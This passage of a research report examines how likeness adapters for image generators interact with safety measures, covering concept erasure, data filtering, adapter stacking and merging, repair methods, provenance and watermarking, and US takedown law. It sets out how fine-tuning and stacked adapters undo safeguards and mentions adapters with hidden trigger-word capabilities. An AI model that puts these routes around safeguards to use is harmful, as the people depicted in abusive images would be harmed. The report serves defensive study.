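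After UCE, LoRA fine-tuning brought back none of the erased celebrities, and fine-tuning all the weights brought back very few. This is probably because of how UCE edits the model. It calculates a direct change to the layers that connect words to pictures, so that a celebrity's name leads to a general concept such as "a person". ESD instead trains the model to respond to the name as if the prompt were empty, which leaves much of the model's information about the face in place.

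The paper also explains the failures mathematically, using a simplified linear model. If $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the erased concept and the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, the pull back towards the erased concept is at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the amount of noise in the picture at that step. The pull is zero only if there is no overlap. Faces have a great deal in common, so training on one set of celebrities is likely to overlap with another. Real image models aren't linear, however, and the formula can't predict how many people will return.

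Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested 11 erasure methods on sexual, violent and other harmful content. They fine-tuned each model on harmless pictures and scored how well its safety held up. If $\Delta_h$ is the change in the percentage of harmful outputs, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no change, and a higher score means the model became safer. Nine of the 11 methods scored above 0.5 after LoRA fine-tuning, and seven did after fine-tuning of all the weights. When the researchers repeated the full fine-tuning with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, only five methods averaged above 0.5.

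Alam and colleagues describe these results as frequent breakdowns, but their formula implies fairly small changes. The lowest score after LoRA fine-tuning was 0.087, which corresponds to a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in harmful outputs. LoRA's better results may also be partly due to shorter training, since the LoRA runs made one to three passes through the data and the full fine-tuning runs made 10 to 20.

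The two studies disagree about some methods. For ESD, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images rose from 55% to 84%, whereas Alam and colleagues found a slight improvement in their main test. The teams used different prompts and software to judge the images, so it remains unclear how well ESD protects a model. Both teams also did their further training on the erased model itself. Most adapters on a hub were trained on an ordinary base model, and loading one onto an erased model could have a different effect.

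Even a perfect erasure method would offer little protection from likeness adapters, because a developer can erase only the people on a list, and the list would mostly contain people the model can already depict. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that personalising a model with DreamBooth could restore erased concepts. The paper calls this a potential paradox, because personalisation is meant to add the kind of knowledge that erasure removes.

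### Filtering the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested whether developers could prevent CSAM by removing children from a model's training data. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for illegal content. If a model trained without children can't generate a child wearing glasses, it should also struggle to generate CSAM.

The filtering was incomplete. The best of more than 20 automated methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures in a dataset of the size that developers commonly use. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered data and counted the attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, this is the smallest $n$ for which

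$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

With simple prompts, the filtered models took 12 attempts on one dataset and nine on the other. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt, so the filter was a minor obstacle. After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, a filtered model took at most one more attempt than an unfiltered one. Filtering made the children look about seven years older before fine-tuning and about three years older afterwards.

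The team also personalised filtered and unfiltered models to individual children. There was no significant difference between the two in how recognisable raters found each child. The researchers thought it unethical to show the pictures to outsiders, so the test was small, with five raters from the team and ten pictures per child from each model. It can't rule out a modest benefit from filtering, but a developer would need a much larger benefit to rely on filtering.

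A perfect filter would not have solved the problem either. The researchers showed this with a Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the model could not have seen in training. Prompts alone never produced the character, but after LoRA fine-tuning on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses.

Like that character, most private people are unknown to the base model. It has never learned their faces, just as if they had been filtered out of its training data, and a likeness adapter adds the missing information. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". Filtering can still make misuse harder on a closed service that controls fine-tuning.

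### Standard models compared with community versions

Removing a model's external filters shows how much safety its weights provide. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) removed them from three standard models and two community versions advertised as able to make sexual content. Human annotators judged 1,500 pictures, including 50 from each model for every kind of harmful prompt.

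| Model | Type | Sexual prompts that produced sexual images | Violent prompts that produced violent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | Standard | 66% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Standard | 36% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Standard | 32% | 74% |
| AbsoluteReality | Community | 54% | 84% |
| Juggernaut-XL | Community | 50% | 96% |

The standard models already had little resistance to the prompts, especially the violent ones. Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL, is the only model that can be compared directly with its parent. It produced sexual images for 25 of 50 prompts, while Stable Diffusion XL did so for 16. That difference could be due to chance, but in the paper's full collection, an automated classifier flagged 32.6% of Juggernaut-XL's pictures and 10.6% of Stable Diffusion XL's.

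The classifier was correct on 98% of the images it flagged as sexual, but it missed about 70% of the sexual images the annotators found. It flagged only 10.4% of Flux's pictures, even though Flux had the highest rate in the human study. The annotators' totals include mild cases, so the classifier may have caught mainly the most explicit pictures, which the community models seem to produce more often.

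Both community models are complete fine-tuned models, not adapters, and their makers wanted them to produce sexual content, so the comparison can't show what happens when someone adds an ordinary adapter. It does show why a likeness adapter can be dangerous without weakening any safeguard, since the adapter only has to supply the face if the base model already makes sexual images.

### Why separate checks don't add up

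Suppose that a hub tests every adapter on its own and accepts only those that leave the base model's safeguards working. Users can still stack the accepted adapters, and small losses of safety may accumulate. A toy model illustrates this. Let the safeguard start with a margin of 1.0, let adapter $i$ remove $c_i$ of it at full strength, and let $s_i$ be the strength the user chooses. The remaining margin is

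$$m = 1.0 - \sum_i s_i c_i$$

and the safeguard works as long as $m$ is above zero. If each of two adapters removes 0.6, either one leaves a margin of 0.4 and passes the hub's test. Together they leave −0.2, and the safeguard fails. At half strength they would remove only 0.6 between them, so the result also depends on settings that the hub doesn't control.

A hub could set a stricter limit for each file. To protect stacks of up to six adapters, the largest number in Alibaba's service records, no adapter could remove more than about 0.17. That rule might reject many adapters that are harmless in normal use. It would also fail if the effects of real adapters did not simply add up, since one adapter might cancel another's effect, or two might do more damage together than separately. Ding showed in March 2026 that adapters that are harmless alone can be unsafe together.

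Testing every combination isn't practical. For the 221,304 adapters that Wagner and Cetinic counted on Civitai, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{221{,}304 \times 221{,}303}{2} \approx 24.5\ \text{billion}$$

At one second each, a single processor would need about 776 years to test every pair. Many pairs would not work because the adapters belong to different base models. But even if a hub tested only pairs that combine a likeness adapter with another kind, it would have up to 6.3 billion to check. Larger stacks and different strengths would add many more combinations.

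Testing a sample of combinations is more realistic. The 1,000 most downloaded adapters form 499,500 pairs, which one processor could test in about 58 days at ten seconds per pair. A hub that generates pictures on its own servers could also see which adapters its users combine and test those combinations first. Neither approach would cover rare combinations, and detectors that examine one file at a time can't cover them either. Paul's detector also rated every adapter made by an unfamiliar method as safer than the harmful ones it had learned to recognise.

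To learn whether stacking creates new risk, researchers need four measurements. Let $h_0$ be the rate of harmful outputs from the base model, $h_1$ and $h_2$ the rates with each adapter alone, and $h_{12}$ the rate with both. The extra effect of the combination is

$$I = h_{12} - h_1 - h_2 + h_0$$

If the rates were, hypothetically, 2% for the base model, 5% and 4% for the individual adapters, and 30% for the pair, $I$ would be 23 percentage points. Testing only the pair would show the 30% rate but not how much of it came from combining the adapters.

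### What ordinary merging does

Most measurements of merging come from language models, and some are reassuring. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten pairings of models tuned for different tasks and found that the merged models still rarely complied with plain harmful requests.

Other abilities decline more. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four ordinary adapters on a version of Llama 3.1. Simple merging cut the model's score on school maths problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%, but hardly changed its score on a harder maths test. Two methods that merge adapters more carefully kept the school maths score close to the original. When the merged set included a defective adapter, the loss on school maths roughly doubled. The paper did not measure safety, but the uneven losses are a reason to test safety separately instead of assuming it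 will follow general ability.

A model can also keep one form of safety while losing another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small language model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a request was. They then merged the two copies with equal weight, using four methods.

| Model | Refused adversarial harmful requests | Graded harm correctly |
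|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Tuned to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% |
| Tuned to grade harm | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| The four merged versions | 81.1–85.3% | 0.6–12.9% |

The merged model passed tests of refusal but did not grade accurately, so testing only refusals would have made the merge look successful. The two copies had learned changes in almost unrelated directions, so the changes did not simply cancel each other out. But the refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the other training, and its effect dominated. Using less refusal data reduced the imbalance but did not restore accurate grading. The experiment merged complete models with one billion weights, and larger models or small adapters may behave differently.

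*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging a tuned model back towards its original version lowered safety scores on a test of toxic language but barely changed scores for hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge creates no new risk because the result is at least as safe as the original model, which anyone can already download. This argument doesn't extend to likeness adapters, because the original model usually can't draw a private person and the adapter lets it do so.

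### Repairing an adapter or a merged model

Some researchers have tried to restore safety after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, compares a language model's weights before and after its developer's safety training:

$$V = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

$V$ shows the direction in which safety training moved the model. Where an adapter's correction points too far from $V$, Safe LoRA replaces it with the part that points along $V$. The method needs no training data, so a hub could in principle apply it to a finished adapter file.

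A later comparison was less favourable. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reported that Safe LoRA had a harmful score of 18.0, where lower is safer, and an accuracy of 63.3% on the user's own task. The paper's own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, scored 8.4 and 77.5%. The researchers had an interest in their own method winning, but a trade-off between safety and accuracy can't explain the result, because Safe LoRA did worse on both.

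Buffer-and-Reinforce trains the user's adapter alongside a temporary one, which leaves less harmful information in the user's file. It then merges in a separate adapter that strengthens safety, after removing the parts that would interfere with the user's task. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do all of this, but a hub can't, because the adapters it receives are already trained. People who run a model at home can also leave out the safety adapter.

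*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes merging as a way to improve safety that takes little compute, but recommends testing the merged model in several ways. Adding safeguards can also cause problems. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one kind of safeguard stopped working properly on image models that had undergone concept erasure. This safeguard steers a model away from harmful content during generation. The paper's remedy requires a set of harmful images, which would be a serious obstacle where those images are illegal.

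### LoRAShield

*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the defence that best fits the way hubs work. It proposes that a hub edit an adapter before anyone downloads it. Someone sharing an adapter of their own face, for example, could ask the hub to stop the adapter from producing nude images. The hub doesn't need the training pictures to make this edit.

Let $c_t$ be the text for the unwanted content, $c$ the text for acceptable content, and $\Delta W$ the original adapter's correction. In simplified form, the method looks for an edited correction $\Delta\hat{W}$ that minimises

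$$\lVert c_t(W_0+\Delta\hat{W}) - c\,(W_0+\Delta W)\rVert^2 + \eta\,\lVert\Delta\hat{W}-\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the edited adapter respond to the unwanted words as the original adapter responded to acceptable ones. The second keeps the edit small so that the adapter remains useful, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method also covers related words suggested by a language model and accounts for small changes to the weights. It then compresses the result back into two thin matrices.

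Chen and colleagues tested removing nudity from two style adapters on three base models. Software found nudity in 28–74% of pictures from the original adapters and 2–13% from the edited ones. Editing each adapter took about 14 seconds. At that speed, one processor would need about five and a half days to edit all 33,804 likeness adapters that Wagner and Cetinic counted. Each further type of content would take more time.

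The researchers also merged one edited style adapter with popular adapters from Civitai. The edited adapter produced nudity in 2% of pictures by itself and in at most 8% when merged. This is encouraging, but only one of the five combinations was a demanding test. In that combination, the original adapter produced nudity in 70% of pictures and the edited one in 8%. In the other four, the rate was no more than 22% even before editing, and with a celebrity adapter it was only 6%.

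The evidence on real people is more limited. Chen and colleagues edited an adapter of a public figure, but to remove blood rather than nudity. A case study covered sexual images made with a celebrity adapter but gave no figures. In the stack test, they measured nudity, but the adapter they protected was for a 3D drawing style.

LoRAShield also leaves the likeness intact by design. This suits someone who wants to share an adapter of their own face, but it doesn't help someone who never agreed to the adapter and wants it removed. A hub could edit every likeness adapter without waiting for a request, but copies already downloaded would not change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't stop a determined person, and they aim to make casual misuse harder.

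### How far results from language models apply

| Defence | Source of the test | Image model | Stack of adapters | Real person's likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | Suriyakumar and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, celebrities |
| Concept erasure | Alam and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Data filtering | Creţu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, individual children |
| Safe LoRA | *Jailbreak to Protect* | No | No | No |
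| Buffer-and-Reinforce | *Jailbreak to Protect* | No | Only with its own safety adapter | No |
| LoRAShield | Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, protecting a style adapter | Limited, and not measured for nudity |

Stacking adapters involves the same arithmetic in language and image models, because each adapter adds a correction to the model's weights. It is therefore reasonable to expect some problems from language models to appear in image models too. A large correction may overwhelm a small one, and a merged model may lose one safety property while keeping another.

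The percentages don't carry over to image models that never refuse requests, so a language model that still refuses 85% of harmful requests after merging provides no estimate for them. Safe LoRA is also hard to apply to image models because it needs versions of the same model from before and after safety training. An image model and its concept-erased version might serve as that pair, but at best this would help keep out the erased content, which never included a private person's face.

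For likeness adapters, tests on image models deserve much more weight, and they point to two separate problems. Nothing in the base model reliably stops an adapter from adding a face. Safeguards against sexual content might still limit what people can do with that face, but tests of stacked adapters have so far been too narrow to show how well. A better experiment would use adapters of consenting adults and a harmless stand-in for sexual content, such as the glasses Creţu and colleagues used. Researchers would load each adapter alone and in pairs onto a protected model, and measure separately how recognisable the person is and how often the forbidden content appears.

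## Tests of tracing an adapter to its source

Researchers can often tell from an adapter's weights which base model it belongs to, but not who made it or whose photographs it was trained on. Tracing a finished picture to one adapter is also difficult unless someone added a hidden mark beforehand.

Provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from, therefore covers three questions that need different evidence:

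- Who made the adapter, and with what data?
- Which base model does it derive from?
- Which adapter made a given picture?

### What adapter files record about their makers

How much training information an adapter file contains depends largely on the program used to train the adapter. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, one program produced the 21% of files with detailed training records, and another produced the 45% with sparse records. A sparse record is therefore weak evidence that the maker had something to hide.

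Even the detailed records, which describe the image collection and how often captions and trigger words appeared, don't show who took the photographs or whether the person in them agreed. Uploaders can also change or delete the records.

Africa and colleagues searched 13,224 of the detailed records for two signs of a hidden capability: a rare trigger word, and training that keeps the adapter's behaviour ordinary without it. Only 22 adapters had both. Hidden capabilities may be rare, but people who build them also have good reason not to publish their training details.

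### What a signature proves

A digital signature can make such a record hard to alter. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the method. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the files can recalculate the hashes and check them against the signed list.

The publisher can also sign claims about how a model was made or what properties it has. Each claim has the form "as attested by identity A", so a valid signature proves that A made the claim but not that the claim is true. Someone could publish an adapter that imitates a stranger and sign a claim that the stranger consented. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is that people can stop trusting A, which matters to a large company but hardly at all to someone with a new account.

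Some hubs have tried signing models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account identity and records the event in a public log. Both projects are meant to prevent tampering and false attribution, such as a fake account posing as Meta. Neither tests whether signing deters people from uploading abusive adapters.

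Few people sign voluntarily. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries where programmers share software:

| Registry | Signing in 2023 | Items signed | Signatures that were valid | Items validly signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
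| Maven Central | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% | About 71% |
| Docker Hub | Optional | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Optional, withdrawn in May | 0.2% | 48.4% | About 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% | About 0.015% |

On Hugging Face, 296 of about 2 million changes had a valid signature. Only one registry in the study required signing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, but the gap is very large. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid, probably because its signing tool checks each one as it creates it. A hub that wanted signed adapters would therefore do best to require signatures and generate them automatically, as Kaggle's prototype does.

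### What verified accounts would cost

A signature tied to a hub account shows that two files came from the same account, but not who owns it. The hub would have to check an identity document or something similar to learn that. Such checks would make bans harder to escape, since a banned uploader would need another person's identity to return, and would let investigators request the account owner's name.

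Tracing would also put lawful makers at risk. Mink and colleagues interviewed sex workers who made AI pictures of themselves, and a leak could connect their legal names to that work. Public logs add to the risk. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes logging each signature with a short-lived certificate bound to the developer's identity. If that identity were a legal name, the maker could not easily withdraw it later.

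A hub could reduce this risk by checking makers' identities privately and signing their adapters under pseudonyms. Visitors would see a stable name with a history, and only the hub could connect it to a person. Makers would still have to trust the hub to protect the records, which a small hobby site might not be able to do.

### Consent records

Voice-cloning companies have gone furthest in recording consent. Until September 23, 2026, Speechify accepted a name and an email address as evidence that a speaker had agreed, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. It now requires a read-aloud check like the one the Turkish voice system uses before training an adapter. Speechify keeps the recording as the consent record (*Voice cloning consent*).

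Such checks have been far from universal. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. Speechify was among the six.

Speechify can enforce its rule because it makes the clone on its own servers and can refuse to make it. A model hub, by contrast, receives an adapter that someone has already trained. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a similar "voice consent gate" and supplies example code for developers to build on, but it does not make the gate a condition for uploading voice models.

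To apply the idea to likeness adapters, a hub could require a statement signed by the person depicted instead of by the uploader. It would list the adapter's hash, the permitted uses and an end date. The hub would then not have to rely on an uploader's unverifiable claim that a spouse or client had agreed, but it would still have to confirm that the signer was the person depicted. Any retrained version would need a new statement because its hash would be different.

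An actor's agent could manage this paperwork, but a fan who makes memes of footballers probably couldn't get the players to sign. The rule would remove many harmless adapters along with the abusive ones.

### Rebuilding a model's family tree

Hubs also rely on uploaders to name the base model. On Hugging Face, that field is optional, nobody verifies it, and over 60% of models document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues that researchers will have to infer the missing relationships from the weights.

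Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, showed how to do this. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a parent and child have similar weights. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the method measures distance by the rank of the difference between their weight matrices:

$$d(u,v) = \max_{\ell}\ \text{rank}(u_\ell - v_\ell)$$

Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model, one at rank 8 and the other at rank 16. Each result differs from the base by a matrix of at most that rank, but the two can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24. Linking the models with the lowest-rank differences therefore connects each fine-tuned model to the base.

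Distance alone can't show which model came first. For this, Horwitz and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

$$k = \frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(w-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

Here $w$ is a weight and $\mu$ is the average weight in its layer. Kurtosis tended to rise during general training and fall during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

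The team tested this on groups of 105 image-recognition models, each group descended from five unrelated base models. The method recovered every parent-child link when the LoRA ranks varied and 96% when they were the same. With ordinary fine-tuning it recovered 94%. For a mixture of both kinds, the paper gives 83% in one place and 90% in another. On five public versions of Stable Diffusion, the method got all but one link right. Anyone using it must already know which models are general and which are specialised, and the team hasn't tested it on a collection close to the size of a hub.

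In later work on language models, Bin Adil and Aamir identified the correct parent in 13 of 13 cases, with no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%, and a rate that high would produce many errors across a hub. For one merged model, their estimates of each parent's share were within 0.011 of the published values.

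Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, perfectly separated a model's descendants from unrelated models, even when the descendants had been fine-tuned, merged with a LoRA or compressed. If a company offers a model as a service without releasing its weights, investigators can compare the models' answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found this practical and fairly accurate on more than 600 models from Hugging Face.

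### Matching an adapter file to its base model

Those methods examine complete models. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, worked with adapters alone. They trained 168 of them, three for each combination of seven base models and eight image-recognition tasks. They then turned each adapter's corrections into one long list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

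| Two separately trained adapters with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same base model and the same task | 0.424 |
| The same base model and different tasks | 0.014 |
| Different base models and the same task | 0.0002 |

Separately trained base models arrange similar features in different internal positions, so their adapters' corrections for the same task point in almost unrelated directions. Comparing each adapter with known examples identified the right base model all 168 times. This worked even when the examples came only from other tasks, whereas comparing the size of the corrections was right 26% of the time.

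Tracing adapters on a hub would be harder. The seven base models had been trained separately, but many popular image models are fine-tuned versions of one another. Adapters for closely related models probably look more alike, so the method might identify the model family but not the exact version.

Kawamoto and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a particular adapter inside a merged one. They could always tell when it had been left out without a replacement. When they replaced it with an independently trained adapter for the same base model and task, the best detector's AUROC fell to 0.78. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it found only 52% of the adapters that were present. If likeness adapters behave similarly, investigators would struggle to prove which of two makers' adapters of the same actor went into a merged file.

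### Wrong bases and near-empty files

*Audit Before You Merge* shows that picking adapters from a search page can be unreliable. It checked whether language-model adapters on Hugging Face declared a base that exactly matched the intended model, and whether their corrections were large enough to have an effect.

Searches for two base models returned 80 adapters, of which only six passed. The researchers could load 62. Of these, 41 (66%) had a different declared base, and 11 (18%) were nearly empty.

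The 66% figure measures how often someone choosing from the search results would get an adapter for the wrong model. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of uploaders mislabelled their work. A search for one version of a model often returned adapters openly labelled for an earlier version, and these may have worked well with that version.

Using an adapter with the wrong base model can badly hurt performance. The adapter that did most of the harm in the paper's merging tests was listed for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3. Adding it to a merge of four sound adapters cut the score on school maths problems from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick test with ten short prompts didn't reveal the fault because the two versions are so similar. The audit caught it by checking the base model the uploader had declared, so it would have missed the fault if that declaration had been wrong.

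The near-empty files show that a page can advertise an ability the adapter doesn't have. The audit didn't cover image adapters, so its 18% figure can't be used to correct the counts of likeness adapters on Civitai.

### Hidden marks in pictures

Developers can build a watermark into an image model so that every picture it makes carries a pattern that software can read but people can't easily see. How well the watermark survives fine-tuning depends on where in the model they put it. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) put one in the part that composes the picture, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 50 unmarked images. Even after gentle training, software read only 82% of the watermark's bits correctly in one model and 76% in another, where guessing would give 50%. A watermark in the decoder, the part that turns the model's internal result into pixels,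 was unaffected.

Neither kind identifies the adapter. In *LoRA-Key*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that people can also use an adapter with an unmarked base model. They propose instead a small watermark adapter that carries a 48-bit message identifying the creator. The creator trains it once, then adds it to every adapter before release.

In tests with adapters for particular subjects, software read 98.2% of the watermark's bits correctly, and 97.9% after changes such as compression and blurring. Wang and colleagues report that the watermark also survives fine-tuning and combination with other adapters. The subjects came from the DreamBooth collection of pets and belongings, so these results don't show how well the watermark works on faces.

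Matching a picture to a creator also requires a threshold. If the bits read from an unmarked picture are random, the chance that at least 41 of 48 match a given message is

$$\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{48} \approx 3.1\times10^{-7}$$

That is strong evidence when investigators already suspect one creator, but searching among many raises the risk of a false match. Civitai's "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, and if each had its own message, about one unmarked picture in 1,100 would match an account by chance. The true rate could be higher, because the bits may not be random. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *AuthenLoRA* that earlier systems often found messages in unmarked pictures, and they trained theirs to return only zeros for these.

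AuthenLoRA builds a watermark into the adapter during training and can change the watermark's message afterwards. An adapter's maker could therefore give each customer a copy with a different number and trace a leaked picture to the customer who made it. *LoRAGuard* (2025) reports that its adapter watermark remained detectable after fine-tuning on about ten images.

People can also mark photographs before posting them. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) found that such marks can reappear in pictures from a model trained on the marked photographs, but that someone can remove the marks completely without harming the training.

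### Signed pictures and attribution without a mark

C2PA, a standard backed by technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a picture instead of hiding a pattern in it. The record can name the camera or AI tool and list later edits. Changing the picture without updating the record makes the signature invalid. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and software on a home computer may never create one. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake.

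When a picture has no watermark or record of its source, software can look for statistical traces that a particular model leaves in its pictures. Africa and colleagues note that such methods are hard to validate because developers rarely disclose their test sets. Attribution is especially difficult for likeness adapters because several makers may have trained adapters of the same person using the same photographs and base model.

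The methods hold up differently once a file leaves the hub:

| Method | After fine-tuning | After merging | On a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on an adapter | Needs a new signature | Needs a new signature | Works if someone checks it |
| Base model inferred from weights | Usually survives | Often survives | Requires access to the file |
| Watermark in the composing part of the model | Fades | Not tested in the study above | Only with the marked model |
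| Watermark in the decoder | Survives | Should survive if the decoder is unchanged | Only with the marked decoder |
| Watermark in an adapter | Survived in tests | LoRA-Key survived in tests | Only with a marked adapter |
| C2PA record on a picture | Depends on the software | Depends on the software | Only if the software writes it |

### What this gives a victim

Most of these tools protect makers from people who copy their work. A creator who fears theft has a reason to sign and watermark an adapter, but someone who makes an adapter that imitates a classmate has strong reasons not to. Voluntary records therefore help honest makers prove what they did but provide little information about other makers.

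An adapter's resemblance to its base model is harder to avoid because it comes from the training itself. It is also the least useful clue for a victim, since thousands of people may use the same base model and identifying it doesn't narrow the search much. Identifying the base model can help a hub choose the right detector, because the methods used to infer an adapter's purpose from its weights need a separate version for each base model.

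A hub could add its own watermark to every adapter on its site before anyone downloads it, since LoRA-Key can mark an adapter without retraining it. A victim could learn from the mark in a picture which hub to contact, but not who made the picture. If the hub also required verified accounts, they could provide evidence about who uploaded the adapter. Both measures would help only after the harm, and only if the adapter had passed through that hub.

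Faster removal is the more practical benefit. At present, someone who finds an adapter of themselves may have to convince a moderator that they never agreed to it. If the hub required a consent record for every adapter of a real person, the moderator would only have to confirm that the adapter depicts a real person and has no valid record. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the pages they examined, so nearly all the likeness adapters on Civitai before its ban would have been removable under such a rule.

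The same rule could prevent some casual uploads to that hub, and Maven Central's experience suggests that people will comply with a requirement when they can't publish without it.

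## What the law asks of a hub

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union specifically requires hubs to keep consent records for likeness adapters. As of December 2026, most of a hub's duties begin when someone reports a sexual image, or when a tool is evidently meant for making such images. An adapter whose page shows only an ordinary portrait can produce sexual images too, yet fall outside most of these rules. European data protection law gives the person depicted the strongest grounds for demanding the adapter's removal.

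### Content, tool or both

Gorwa and Veale explain why rules for hosting images fit models poorly. A model can count as content, because people can retrieve training material from it. It is also a tool that people can use for purposes its maker never considered. A moderator can look at a reported image and decide whether it is illegal, but an adapter file contains no image to judge.

UK law on CSAM covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, and the definition includes data that someone could convert into one. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could sometimes meet this definition, but they leave open whether that happens when the model comes with a prompt that produces an illegal picture, when someone publicises such a prompt, or as soon as the model can produce the picture. The last reading would cover a great many general image models.

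For models as tools, Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a hub could act, each of which resembles a standard of legal responsibility:

| Ground for acting | Legal counterpart | Possible evidence about an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker intended | Intent | Its title, description and tags |
| Misuse that has already happened | Knowledge | A complaint, or pictures made with it |
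| What the model could do | Strict liability | Tests of its capabilities |

Intent is the easiest to check, but the uploader writes most of the evidence for it. Acting on what an adapter can do would avoid that problem but would affect nearly every adapter that imitates a real person.

An early case shows how unprepared hubs were. In 2022, a researcher trained a language model on posts from an internet forum known for extremism and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested leaving the model online with more disclaimers and without the features that made it easy to use, but staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale also examine how GitHub handled hacking tools and deepfake software, and how Civitai handled sexual images and copyright.

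They identify four responses that hubs were developing: licences that limit use, restrictions on access, automated moderation, and writing policy in public. They call licensing creative but potentially unsustainable, and many of the safety features flawed. Requiring people to log in before downloading a likeness adapter would at least leave a record for investigators, but a licence that prohibits sexual use has little effect on an anonymous person with a home computer.

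### An invented case

Suppose a hub hosts an adapter of a private person, uploaded by a stranger. The page shows one ordinary portrait and doesn't mention consent. The person depicted finds the page and wants the adapter removed, but has no evidence that anyone has used it to make a sexual image.

### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, immediately became a crime in certain circumstances. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

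The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, starts that process by sending the platform a request. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours. It must also remove any copies it can identify with reasonable effort, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to report a platform that hasn't acted after 48 hours. By May 20, 2026, a day after the duty took effect, the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

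A model hub is probably a "covered platform". The definition that Nelson Mullins (2025), another law firm, quotes includes a website that "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". Mondaq's *Take It Down Act Signed Into Law* lists exclusions for internet providers, email services and sites that mostly offer curated material, none of which describes a hub full of users' uploads.

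The duty applies to intimate images, however, so the hub in the invented case could leave the adapter online. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because the federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into an image. That argument is weak here, since the adapter can't become a picture on its own, and its page suggests only portraits. If someone later used the adapter to make a realistic nude and posted it in the hub's gallery, the hub would have to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, but it could keep the adapter.

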